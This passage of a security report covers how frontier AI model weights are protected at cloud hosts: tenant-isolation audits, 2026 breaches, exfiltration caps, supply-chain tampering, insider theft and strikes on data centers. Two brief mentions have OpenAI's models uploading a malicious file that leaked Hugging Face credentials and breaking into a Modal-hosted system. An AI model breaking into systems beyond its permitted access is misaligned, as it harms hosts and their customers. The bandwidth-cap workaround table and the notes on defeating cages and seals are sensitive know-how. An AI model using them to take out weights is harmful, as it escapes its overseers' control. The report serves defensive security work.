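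VentureBeat cites a survey by an industry group and a research firm in which 75 percent of organizations said they were adopting confidential computing. Jain and colleagues write that most AI models still run without it. Both could be true, since a company can adopt the technology for its payroll data without using it on its GPUs.

The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, which fits a technology that only partly works and that few developers are known to use for their most valuable models. For it to work fully and be used more widely, chip designers will have to protect the memory, and cloud engineers will have to make the feature work across whole clusters. Developers will also have to insist on holding the keys, because a host that holds them can get to the weights even if the hardware is perfect.

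## How well do cloud companies separate and protect their customers?

Few developers are known to run their main models under confidential computing, so the weights still depend largely on ordinary cloud security. An outsider is more likely to steal them than the host's own leaders are. The outsider might rent a machine near the target, buy a stolen password or use a flaw the host hasn't fixed yet. Cloud security engineers try to stop such attacks, but tests and breaches in 2026 suggest that some newer AI clouds are bad at stopping them. There is much less public evidence about the hyperscalers.

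### The daily work

Cloud companies make money by letting customers share equipment. Tenant isolation means the measures that stop one customer from reaching another's data or machines, and engineers have to build it separately for every kind of shared equipment.

The main ways to separate customers on a server are containers and virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server share the same operating system core. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program that breaks out of a container inside it must still break out of the virtual machine.

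On the frontend network, engineers give each customer a virtual private network. The backend network between accelerators often uses InfiniBand, a fast connection with its own system of keys. One key determines which machines can communicate, and others stop a customer from changing the network's settings. Storage needs permissions for each customer's files, and no customer should be able to reach the management network.

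The company Lava Labs includes unsafe sharing between customers and insecure management networks in its list of ten risks for AI data centers, according to SecurityWeek. Lava Labs thinks AI makes these old problems worse because equipment designed for trusted operators now runs valuable work for unrelated customers.

Much of the remaining work is maintenance. Engineers compare the software on thousands of servers with public notices of new flaws, then install updates without ruining customers' long-running jobs. They also manage the keys that programs use to log in to each other. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, has advertised for engineers who can give each person and program only the access they need, and only when they need it. The advertisement also asks for experience detecting attacks from access logs, network traffic and application behavior.

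### The tests of 25 providers

The SemiAnalysis tests mentioned earlier are the broadest public look at how well AI clouds do this work. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers for ClusterMAX, the firm's rating of AI clouds. They worked mostly with the access a customer would have, and also interviewed customers and providers.

The security part began as a check that software was up to date and grew into full audits, which the testers did for free. They used public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old, and looked for settings that providers had got wrong, but invented no new attacks. Some AI models helped but many refused, and the testers wrote most of their demonstration code by hand or with open-weight models.

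| Shared equipment | What the testers found | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | A known flaw let a program escape its container | Update the software; put a virtual machine around each customer's containers |
| Frontend network | No virtual separation between some customers | A private network for each customer |
| Backend network | Missing or wrong InfiniBand keys | Remove the default group that includes every machine; set all the keys |
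| Storage | Permissions that the storage servers didn't enforce properly | Enforce permissions; isolate the storage network |
| Management network | Management controllers open to customers | Close it to all customers |
| Monitoring | One key that could read every customer's records | Separate records and credentials |
| Network cards with built-in computers | At least one server with an open link to the card's computer | Lock the card; reinstall its software between customers |

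The most serious case combined several mistakes. The provider's customers shared both the Kubernetes control system and the servers. The software was more than two years out of date. Traffic between customers wasn't blocked by default, and the program that controls each server was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible ways to run their own code in another customer's account. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account the provider had set up for them.

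One of the real customers on those machines sold answers from open-weight models to the public. An attacker there could have read users' requests and perhaps changed the answers. If a user ran a coding program that executes whatever commands a model suggests, a changed answer could have let the attacker take over that user's computer. Changing answers is an attack on integrity, and it works even if the weights are free to download.

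At another provider, the testers' monitoring page showed another customer's machine beside their own. They reported this, then looked further and found that although the page hid other customers' records, the access key it used could fetch all of them, including those of banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records held details such as processor use, project names and network readings, not the customers' own files, but they would help an attacker choose a target.

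The InfiniBand failures were similar. One provider had created a separate group for the testers but left the default group active, so the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. At a second provider, the network was so badly misconfigured that the testers' own four servers couldn't exchange a basic test message, but the testers could still list 80 machines on the network.

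Across all the tests, the exposed information belonged to banks, telecom companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. Nanos and colleagues don't report reaching anyone's model weights. They generally stopped once they had confirmed a flaw, so we can't tell from their results how far a determined thief would have got.

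The fixes were often simple. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency repaired the flaw within a week. The one with the shared Kubernetes system took a few months and several reminders, then solved the problem mainly by upgrading its software and following the supplier's instructions. No provider missed the testers' 90-day deadline. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers sometimes told those providers' customers and investors. One provider's marketing team asked twice to have a sentence about visible machines removed or softened because it might hurt the brand.

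A deeper problem is that most of the neoclouds had no system for finding out quickly what needed repair. Only a handful automatically tracked security notices, while the others mostly updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Nanos and colleagues think that is too slow now that people can use open-weight models to turn a public notice into a working attack. They recommend joining Nvidia's early-warning program, which tells members about flaws before publication so that they can prepare updates. (Some neoclouds may simply lack the staff for this work.)

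### How far the results apply to frontier models

Nanos and colleagues titled their article *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, but they don't say how many of the 25 providers failed each check. They name almost none of the failing providers, so developers can't use the article to avoid them and outsiders can't check the findings. SemiAnalysis also sells research and benefits from attention to its ratings. However, the testers describe their methods in detail, publish a tool that repeats some of the checks, and say that either the providers or the testers themselves confirmed the repairs.

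The providers lent the clusters for testing. This could bias the results in either direction, since a provider might prepare its best machines or hand over unfinished ones. The second InfiniBand provider blamed one missing key on the rush to get the cluster ready.

The biggest limit is that frontier developers generally rent bare-metal servers from neoclouds and don't share them with other customers, so escaping from a container into another customer's work is mostly irrelevant to them. The shared Kubernetes system is irrelevant too, unless a developer rents a small cluster for a side project and leaves a copy of the weights there.

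Other failures could still affect a developer with a whole cluster to itself. The cluster may share storage, a backend network or a management network with other customers. One provider held a single key that gave full control of every server in the testers' cluster. Some network cards also keep their software when the provider wipes a server. By default, Nvidia's BlueField cards trust whoever administers the server, which on bare metal is the customer, so a previous customer could have altered them.

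The tests show that basic mistakes were easy to find at AI clouds in 2026, but not that attackers could have reached frontier weights. They are better evidence for the value of engineers who work on networks, firmware and provisioning (preparing machines for each new customer) than for those who separate containers on shared servers.

### Are the hyperscalers better?

The top cloud companies probably keep their software more up to date than low-rated providers do, on average. Nanos and colleagues write that the top companies install updates with the same system they use to set up new clusters, so patching is routine. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed four version checks, all of which an unnamed low-rated provider failed. But in another test environment, Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum.

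The hyperscalers also invite more outside scrutiny. Microsoft and Google pay researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, while Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that paid for reports at all. Google's cloud program paid out about $3.6 million in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Amazon's Nitro design removes some of the access that its staff would otherwise have. But nobody has published a test of the hyperscalers' isolation comparable to the one of the neoclouds.

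A large security staff doesn't guarantee good security, as a 2023 breach at Microsoft shows. Attackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, the company's email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported in 2024 that the attackers had used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens. They used the tokens to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the breach. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft couldn't determine how the attackers got the key.

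The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The attackers didn't need to bypass the separation between customers' servers, because a forged token made them look like legitimate users. The same kind of failure could expose stored model weights, even if the host separates its customers' servers well.

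Microsoft responded with a company-wide program, the Secure Future Initiative. It moved its signing keys into protected hardware and automated their replacement. In April 2025, it said the service that signs consumer logins now ran on confidential virtual machines, and that it was moving the equivalent service for businesses to them. These changes address the failure, but the progress reports are Microsoft's own. The review board can't check them because the US government dissolved it in early 2025.

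This history gives some support to Habryka's low opinion of Microsoft, at least as of 2023, but not to his more specific guess that attackers without a state's abilities could get Claude's weights from Microsoft's data centers. That is because the board investigated a state-backed attack on an email service's login system, years before Microsoft offered Claude.

### Flaws that customers never hear about

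Comparing clouds by their number of known flaws doesn't work well, because cloud companies can choose which flaws to disclose. Makers of ordinary software have to tell customers about a flaw because the customers must install the update, but a cloud company can repair its own service without telling anyone.

The review board recommended that cloud companies disclose these flaws too. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council found that they still didn't do so comprehensively. Microsoft and Google had promised in 2024 to issue a CVE, an entry in the main public list of software flaws, for critical flaws in their clouds even when customers don't need to act. But each company decides what counts as critical, and less serious flaws can stay unlisted.

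A flaw without a CVE can't go into the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so US agencies have a harder time warning people about it. The catalog had 1,551 entries in March 2026, compared with about 339,000 in the national database. A company can also avoid acknowledging an incident unless a rule requires it to, and the brief criticizes Oracle's communications about one in 2025.

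Researchers who find a flaw in one cloud have no systematic way to check whether others have it. Separate companies often use the same open-source parts or similar designs, so a flaw may well exist in several clouds. For example, the Nvidia flaw that let the SemiAnalysis testers escape from containers affected customers regardless of which cloud they used. The testers still found it on several providers' machines in 2026, well after Nvidia had fixed it.

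An unofficial database, backed by the security company Wiz, collects known cloud flaws, but companies don't have to contribute. For now, a developer choosing a host can learn more by negotiating the right to inspect it than from public records. An engineer at a hyperscaler who persuaded the company to publish more would also help customers of other clouds, though senior management and lawyers would probably have to make that decision.

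### The breaches of late 2026

Several companies that host or serve AI models reported breaches in the autumn of 2026. None of the breaches is known to have exposed a leading developer's main model, but the Fireworks case came close to the kind of theft that RAND worries about.

Fireworks found on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiles a timeline from the affected companies' notices. Fireworks first said the intruder had reached keys customers used in evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9, it reported more damage. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as saying the October 6 breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

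Fireworks hasn't said how much of any model the intruder got, or whether the pieces were usable. An incomplete set of weights may be worthless, but a nearly finished checkpoint could be valuable. The two notices came a month apart, which is a reason to be cautious about a company's first statement after a breach.

A second intrusion followed on October 24, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The intruder ran an unauthorized job there and reached more customer data. Fireworks, itself a host, was breached through its own host, much as Habryka's argument would predict, although the thieves were ordinary criminals. They apparently wanted to resell access to AI models at the victims' expense. Google's security researchers have warned that such misuse can cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing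 info during October breaches*).

Three of Fireworks' customers traced their own incidents to it:

- Someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. Uber's alerts never went off. This happened on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and two days before Uber heard about it.
- The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which led to Cursor distributing a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for about 11 hours.
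- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of AI chats. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that they came from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces.

None of the companies has confirmed that one intrusion caused all three cases. But they all show that a thief can use a stolen key to get into everything it opens, including places where people have carelessly left more keys. The Hugging Face incident in July involved a similar weakness. OpenAI's models uploaded a malicious file that made one of Hugging Face's programs return its environment variables, the settings it reads when it starts, and these included credentials. The first keys the intruder took from Fireworks were also in environment variables.

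On November 17, intruders breached Spot, a cheap service run by Rackspace, an older cloud company. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) says they used stolen credentials to start their own programs in customers' clusters, where they could read stored passwords and keys. According to IT Masters Mag's *Rackspace cierra Spot Cloud tras brecha de seguridad*, they had access for almost 22 hours. They got in through a monitoring system, the kind SemiAnalysis had found exposed at another provider. Rackspace learned of the intrusion from a customer the next day, and then decided to close the service.

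Two other breaches apparently began with flaws in software that ran inside a host's protections. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, a program the company used to run models on its own servers. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have watched requests on one server even in confidential mode, because SGLang ran inside the protected area. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a system hosted by Modal, whose technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the flaw was in a customer's code. If so, better isolation at Modal wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

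Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that AI hosts have become targets partly because of Anthropic's efforts against distillation, in which another company trains a model on Claude's answers. Buyers who can't get access openly may presumably pay for stolen access. Most of these intruders used valid credentials or got in through neglected software, so detecting intrusions and revoking access quickly matter at least as much as stronger separation between customers.

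### Slowing a thief down

An intruder who gets past these defenses still has to move the weights out, and a cap on outgoing traffic, like the one Anthropic uses, can slow this down. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a normal speed for a data-center connection, but about 18.5 days if a cap limits traffic to 10 megabits a second.

Security staff often need hours or days to notice an intrusion. In 22 hours, the Rackspace intruders could have copied such a file almost 50 times at the higher speed. At the lower speed, they could have copied only about 5 percent of it, which probably wouldn't run as a model. A low limit also makes theft easier to notice, because a connection running at full speed day and night is unusual.

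Thieves can reduce the delay by compressing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. The model loses some quality, but a thief may accept that. Thieves can also split the file and send the pieces through different servers. If the limit applies to each server separately, 20 servers can send 20 times as much as one.

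| How the thief copies the two-terabyte model | Time |
|---|---|
| One connection at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| One connection at 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| Same limit, weights compressed to a quarter | 4.6 days |
| Same limit on each of 20 servers, no compression | 22 hours |
| Same limit on each of 20 servers, weights compressed to a quarter | 5.6 hours |

The limit therefore has to cover everything that leaves the cluster, including traffic over the management network and any route through shared storage. Even then, a thief could send small pieces of the weights among normal traffic for months. Monitoring staff would have to total the outgoing data over weeks as well as look for sudden bursts. If a developer keeps the same weights at three hosts, a thief inside all three could take a third from each.

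A low bandwidth limit is easier to set on some clusters than on others. A limit of 10 megabits a second allows roughly 200,000 words of plain text each second, which might be enough for a cluster that only answers written questions but not for one that produces images and video. Developers also need to move weights between hosts, and each delivery would take weeks at that speed. They need a fast route for these transfers, and a thief will look for it. Requiring two people to approve each transfer and allowing only a short time window for it would help protect that route.

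The host and the developer both have a part in enforcing the limit. The developer knows which traffic is normal, but an intruder with full control of the server can remove a limit set in the developer's software there. Control of the server usually isn't enough to remove a limit in the host's network equipment, though the host's own network administrators could remove it. Some hosts use BlueField cards to enforce network rules, and if a card is badly configured, an intruder who controls the server may be able to reach it and change the rules.

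Contracts should state which security tasks belong to the host and which to the customer. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief*, a sales document, warns that customers who rent bare metal take on more of the security work. A developer might reasonably assume that its host caps outgoing traffic, while the host assumes that the developer does. On rented machines, it is probably safest if the host caps the whole cluster's connection, the developer gets its own copy of the traffic records, and neither can raise the cap alone. On a service like Bedrock, the developer can ask for a limit, but only Amazon's engineers can set it.

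## Who can reach or damage the machines and their parts?

A thief can get around a cap on network traffic by carrying a model out of the data center on a drive. One small drive can hold a two-terabyte model, and a technician who replaces failed drives has a legitimate reason to carry one. Site security staff and hardware teams therefore control who enters a data center, which parts go into the machines and what leaves the building. They can stop many thieves, but they are less likely to notice a well-made tampered part and can't stop a missile strike.

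### Neighbors in a shared building

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that colocation, where several companies keep servers in one building, gives Chinese intelligence an easy way to reach American developers' machines, because a Chinese company can rent the racks next to a developer's instead of hacking it. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who built AI tools for federal agencies. They say landlords rarely reveal who else rents space on the same floor, and space is so scarce that tenants take what they can get. Chinese and American companies are now looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets.

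Shah and Feldman also write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers. That figure is unconfirmed and hard to interpret because they don't define "public". If it means buildings that rent space to any customer, nearly all of them would be colocation sites by definition. They also put colocation at about a fifth of global computing capacity, a figure that is more useful for AI.

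The largest training runs are unlikely to take place one rack away from a Chinese tenant, despite warnings that this could happen to a company's most advanced models. Such a run fills whole halls or buildings, and the biggest sites, such as New Carlisle and Abilene, each serve one main developer. Heat is another obstacle to sharing space. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that racks of AI accelerators draw 30 to 250 kilowatts each, and that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centers can't run such racks without rebuilding.

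Shared floors matter more for smaller clusters, such as those that answer users' requests in a particular country, and for backup storage. A copy of a model stolen from one of these is as useful as a copy stolen from the main site. A developer with dozens of hosting contracts may not know which of its hosts rent space in shared buildings. Shah and Feldman don't describe any case of a neighboring tenant stealing a model.

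A neighbor can usually walk the shared corridors and stand near other tenants' racks, but has no reason to open them. A repair contractor does. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance, and that a technician with regular access could plant a device or swap a component. Once a server is open, its drives, network cards and memory slots are all within reach, including the slots that the TEE.fail attack used to defeat chip protections. Operators rely on a few standard measures to limit both kinds of visitor:

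| Measure | What it does | How someone might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cage: a locked metal enclosure around one customer's racks | Keeps neighbors away from the servers | Leave a listening device just outside; climb over or under a cage that stops short of the true ceiling or floor |
| Cameras and entry logs | Record who came in and when | Borrow a badge; work where a rack blocks the view; rely on nobody checking |
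| Escort | Watches a visitor work | Install an altered part that looks like the real one |
| Tamper seal: a numbered sticker or tag that breaks when someone opens the server | Reveals an unexpected opening | Act during a genuine repair; replace the seal if nobody records the numbers |

Cameras and seals mostly help reveal tampering after it has happened, and only if somebody checks them. An escort can intervene during the work but needs to know what a normal repair looks like. A guard who has never seen the inside of an AI server won't notice an extra component on a network card, so an escort with hardware training is much more useful.

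The tenant can add its own locks and cameras and ask for a floor or building to itself. It can also ask the landlord for the names of its neighbors, which Shah and Feldman consider the least a company handling frontier AI should know. US law does little to help the tenant. A rule from January 2025 would have required companies to keep certain model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. The Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in US data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

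### Repairs, spare parts and old drives

Large clusters need constant repairs. If a site had 100,000 accelerators and 5 percent failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, in addition to failed drives, cables, fans and power supplies. For each repair, a technician goes to the rack, takes an old part out of a server and puts a new one in.

Staff keep spare parts in a locked store and record each serial number from delivery to installation. It helps if different people order, receive and install the parts, so that one dishonest employee can't both bring in an altered part and choose where it goes. Staff can also pick spares at random, so that an attacker who has slipped in a bad network card can't know whether it will end up in a server that handles model weights or one that handles billing.

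Old drives are a more direct risk, because a failed drive may still hold readable data and suppliers often want failed drives back under warranty. If a drive has held checkpoints, the operator should keep it and pay for the replacement. Wiping can miss areas that the drive has marked as damaged, so for the most sensitive data, operators shred the drive and match its serial number to the installation record. Encryption also protects the data, as long as the key was never on the same drive.

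Discarded accelerators pose less risk of data theft because their main memory loses its contents when they lose power. But an accelerator or network card returned from an outside repair shop may contain altered firmware, so staff should treat it like a new delivery.

Good routines can prevent most such losses. Staff know where every drive should be, so they will notice a missing one if they count. Drive disposal is therefore one of the more dependable ways for a host's employees to protect weights, even though it requires little knowledge of AI.

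### From the factory to the rack

Many companies handle a server before it reaches a data center. One makes the accelerators, others make the circuit boards, memory and network cards, and another assembles the server, which then goes through freight companies and warehouses. Someone at any of these stages could add a component or change the firmware. IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment, which probably get less scrutiny than the servers.

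Governments have tampered with hardware on its way to buyers. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked document in which the US National Security Agency described intercepting network equipment bound for foreign buyers, installing spying tools and sending it on. There is no well-documented public case of spies stealing model weights this way, though a successful operation could stay hidden.

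Public evidence is better for accidental flaws. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed one in MegaRAC, software that runs the management controllers in many brands of server. The flaw let anyone who could reach a controller over the network skip the login. One affected model was HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia GPUs and is meant for training AI. An intruder could control or disable the server, or replace its firmware. That June, the US government added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

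Nobody had tampered with these servers, so an inspection would have found exactly the parts and firmware the buyer ordered. To fix them, AMI, which makes MegaRAC, had to write a correction, each server maker had to adapt it, and each host had to install it. IAPS considers weaknesses like this, where several vendors share responsibility, among the most urgent to address. Until the fix was installed, the best protection was to keep customers and outsiders off the management network. Some of the AI clouds that SemiAnalysis tested in 2026 had failed to do this.

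Some hosts buy outside help to secure their firmware. AI Infra Summit's *Beneath the Racks* (2025) announces a talk by Eclypsium's chief executive about an unnamed, fast-growing AI cloud provider that supports work for OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The provider had adopted checks for altered firmware, automated tracking of known flaws and continuous monitoring of its supply chain. The announcement advertises Eclypsium's product and doesn't report what the checks caught, so it is evidence of demand for this work but not that the work succeeds.

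When a server arrives, inspectors can check the seals and serial numbers, compare the circuit boards with photographs of known good ones, and X-ray anything suspicious. They can also check that the firmware has the manufacturer's signature and matches the approved version. Reading the firmware directly from the chip that stores it is safer, because a compromised controller can misreport its firmware.

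These checks should catch swapped parts, crude additions and most unauthorized firmware. They are unlikely to catch firmware signed with a stolen key or a change inside a chip, which would look normal from outside.

An attacker who alters only a few servers also has a good chance of escaping physical inspection. A signature check is quick enough to run on every server, but taking servers apart is slow, so inspectors can only do it to a sample. If an attacker has altered 5 servers in a delivery of 10,000 and inspectors open 500 at random, they have about a 23 percent chance of opening at least one of the five. They would need to open about 1,300 to have an even chance, and they would still have to recognize the alteration.

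Much of the protection therefore has to come from earlier in the supply chain. A host's hardware team can audit factories, buy through fewer middlemen and require chips that won't start with unsigned firmware. The chipmaker's staff can protect the signing keys, which inspectors at the loading dock can't check.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Guards and inspections don't help much against an employee who works with secrets every day. The best-documented case at a company that both hosts models and designs chips involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google.

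Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems behind its AI data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets covered the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department doesn't list any model weights among them. A rival with these secrets would still have to train its own model, but the designs might help an attacker look for flaws in Google's machines.

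The Wire China reports that Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his personal account. On the first day, he uploaded 129 files. A system that looks for copies of known company documents might miss such files because they are new. A bandwidth cap wouldn't have helped either. Ding eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and even if they took up five gigabytes, uploading them at 10 megabits a second would have taken only a little over an hour.

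Google had a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding was in China raising money for his own startup, but he told the investigator that he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding resigned on December 26. He had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, so he must have done so after signing the statement.

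A tip on December 29 revealed that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Google's investigators reviewed his activity logs and found the earlier uploads. They also checked camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the US while Ding was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

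The logs and cameras had recorded what Google needed, but nobody had put the records together. A program that compared badge scans with the location of an employee's logins might have raised an alarm much sooner, as might a full search of Ding's uploads on December 8. One more security employee could have helped, but only with the time and authority to keep investigating after hearing a plausible explanation.

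Screening job applicants probably wouldn't have stopped Ding, who began uploading files three years after he joined, while talking to a Chinese startup about a senior job. Regular questions about outside work and unusual travel are more relevant to a case like this, though employees can lie, as Ding did. Judging staff by national origin would be unfair and a poor guide to risk. The Wire China notes that an earlier series of US prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed.

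A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't prove that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone else. The theft convictions stand, but they don't prove Chinese state espionage.

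On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for such a serious theft. Other thieves have received longer sentences, including a Bay Area man named Gong, who the Justice Department says got nearly four years for stealing trade secrets with military uses. A year in prison may do little to deter theft of technology worth billions, so companies can't rely on the courts alone to prevent it.

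### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

An enemy who only wants to stop the machines from working doesn't need an insider. On March 1, 2026, the day after the US and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out fires. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking, payments and other services.

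Amazon had planned for the loss of a building by dividing each cloud region into at least three zones. The zones are far enough apart that an ordinary accident shouldn't affect more than one, and if one fails, the others take over. But all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, so the same drones can reach them all. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region.

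EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September, Amazon said it couldn't recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Amazon had also run out of ways to recover data that customers hadn't moved out of Bahrain before that region went offline.

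None of these reports mentions frontier weights among the losses, and the buildings were ordinary cloud sites. Large AI sites would be easier to hit and far more expensive to lose. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity. Iran has also threatened, but not attacked, a $30 billion site in the UAE that belongs to OpenAI's Stargate project.

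The strikes have changed plans in the Gulf without stopping construction. More than $100 billion of AI projects have generally gone ahead despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, EnterpriseAM reports. The UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt campus across the country, and its officials have suggested underground buildings and nearby drone defenses. As of September, OpenAI hadn't signed a lease for its share of the campus.

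Oracle has become more secretive about where its data centers are. An executive told The National that the company was reluctant to explain where all its Gulf sites were, in case "bad actors" worked out the locations (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Secrecy might protect a small site in a rented building, but it is unlikely to hide a large AI campus, which draws hundreds of megawatts and is visible from space.

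AP points out that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but were never meant to stop missiles. Air defense is a job for governments. The host's staff can do more before an attack, by arguing against a dangerous location, and after one, by moving work elsewhere if they have kept spare capacity and practiced using it. A developer whose only copy of a checkpoint was in one of the lost buildings would have lost months of training.

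Staff can do much more about attacks that damage a site without explosives. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories list hacking a site's power and cooling controls as another way to weaken a rival's AI, according to Help Net Security. Liquid-cooled racks can overheat quickly if the pumps stop. Engineers can keep the power and cooling controls off the internet, separate them from the office network and install safety cutoffs that work even when an intruder controls the software.

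A strike can also make theft easier. Firefighters, builders and insurers may need to enter a damaged hall that is still full of drives, while the usual locks and cameras have no power. Engineers rushing to copy data to other countries may skip the normal approvals. Encrypted drives and an emergency plan that keeps guards at the site reduce this risk. Keeping backups in several regions protects a developer from losing its weights in an attack, but it also gives thieves more places to steal them from. Each backup site needs the same guards, vetted staff and drive records as the original.

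## What the security jobs are and how close they come to frontier models

The people who track old drives, check firmware and keep customers' networks apart hold many different jobs. Some protect machines that run frontier models today, while others protect chips years before any developer can rent them. Job postings from 2025 and 2026 give a fair picture of the duties, the pay and the experience employers want, but they are a less reliable guide to how much of the work involves frontier models.

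### Hardware security at AI developers

AI developers such as Anthropic have hardware security jobs, as well as hosts and chipmakers. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* posting is for an engineer, with a salary of $405,000. The engineer would design secure boot (the chain of signature checks at start-up) for processors, network switches and management controllers. They would also build attestation systems, attack firmware to find flaws, and write security requirements for bare-metal servers. Anthropic prefers at least eight years in systems security, including five on firmware and hardware. It sponsors visas and lists no security clearance requirement.

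OpenAI wants similar skills for hardware that it designs itself. Its *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* would protect each machine from early design until disposal, which includes giving it an identity at the factory, locking its debugging ports and setting rules for repairs. OpenAI offers $230,000 to $385,000 plus equity and asks for seven years' experience or exceptional accomplishments.

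A hardware specialist can therefore work at a developer without leaving their specialty. OpenAI's engineer would do much of what a chipmaker's security staff do. Anthropic's engineer would have less control over the machines, which other companies design, and would sometimes have to persuade those companies to change them.

### Neoclouds that serve frontier developers

Of 23 security postings from six hosts and chipmakers (Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA), seven, all from Fluidstack and CoreWeave, are for neocloud clusters or buildings that serve leading AI developers. Fluidstack works with Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to its job posting for a *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer*.

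Fluidstack is advertising for a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure* to protect the systems that prepare machines for "some of the largest AI labs in the world". The engineer would also protect the boundary between customers who share infrastructure, so even this job isn't limited to one developer's cluster. Another Fluidstack posting, *Security Engineer, Bare Metal*, covers the security of each server from purchase to disposal, including access to its management controller.

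Fluidstack's *Security Engineer, Network* would look for intruders on training networks and protect the controls for power and cooling. The engineer would also automate the protections so that every new site starts with them. The work can take place on construction sites, and applicants must be able to carry 40 pounds.

CoreWeave's jobs are similar. Its *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security* would lead work on secure boot, firmware signing and attestation across the company's servers and GPUs. Its *Data Center Security Engineer* job has the lowest pay range listed in the sample, at $122,000 to $163,000.

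These descriptions are partly advertising. Fluidstack calls the weights on its machines the "most valuable and most targeted artifacts in technology", but it uses the same passage to recruit network engineers, infrastructure engineers and a director of physical security. CoreWeave mentions "leading AI labs" in its general description of the company. An applicant still needs to ask which customers use the machines they would protect, and whether their team controls the management network or only monitors it.

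### Foundations that many customers share

Fifteen of the 23 postings are for work on hardware, software or buildings that serve many customers. An engineer in one of these jobs may never deal with a frontier developer, even if the developer's models depend on the engineer's work.

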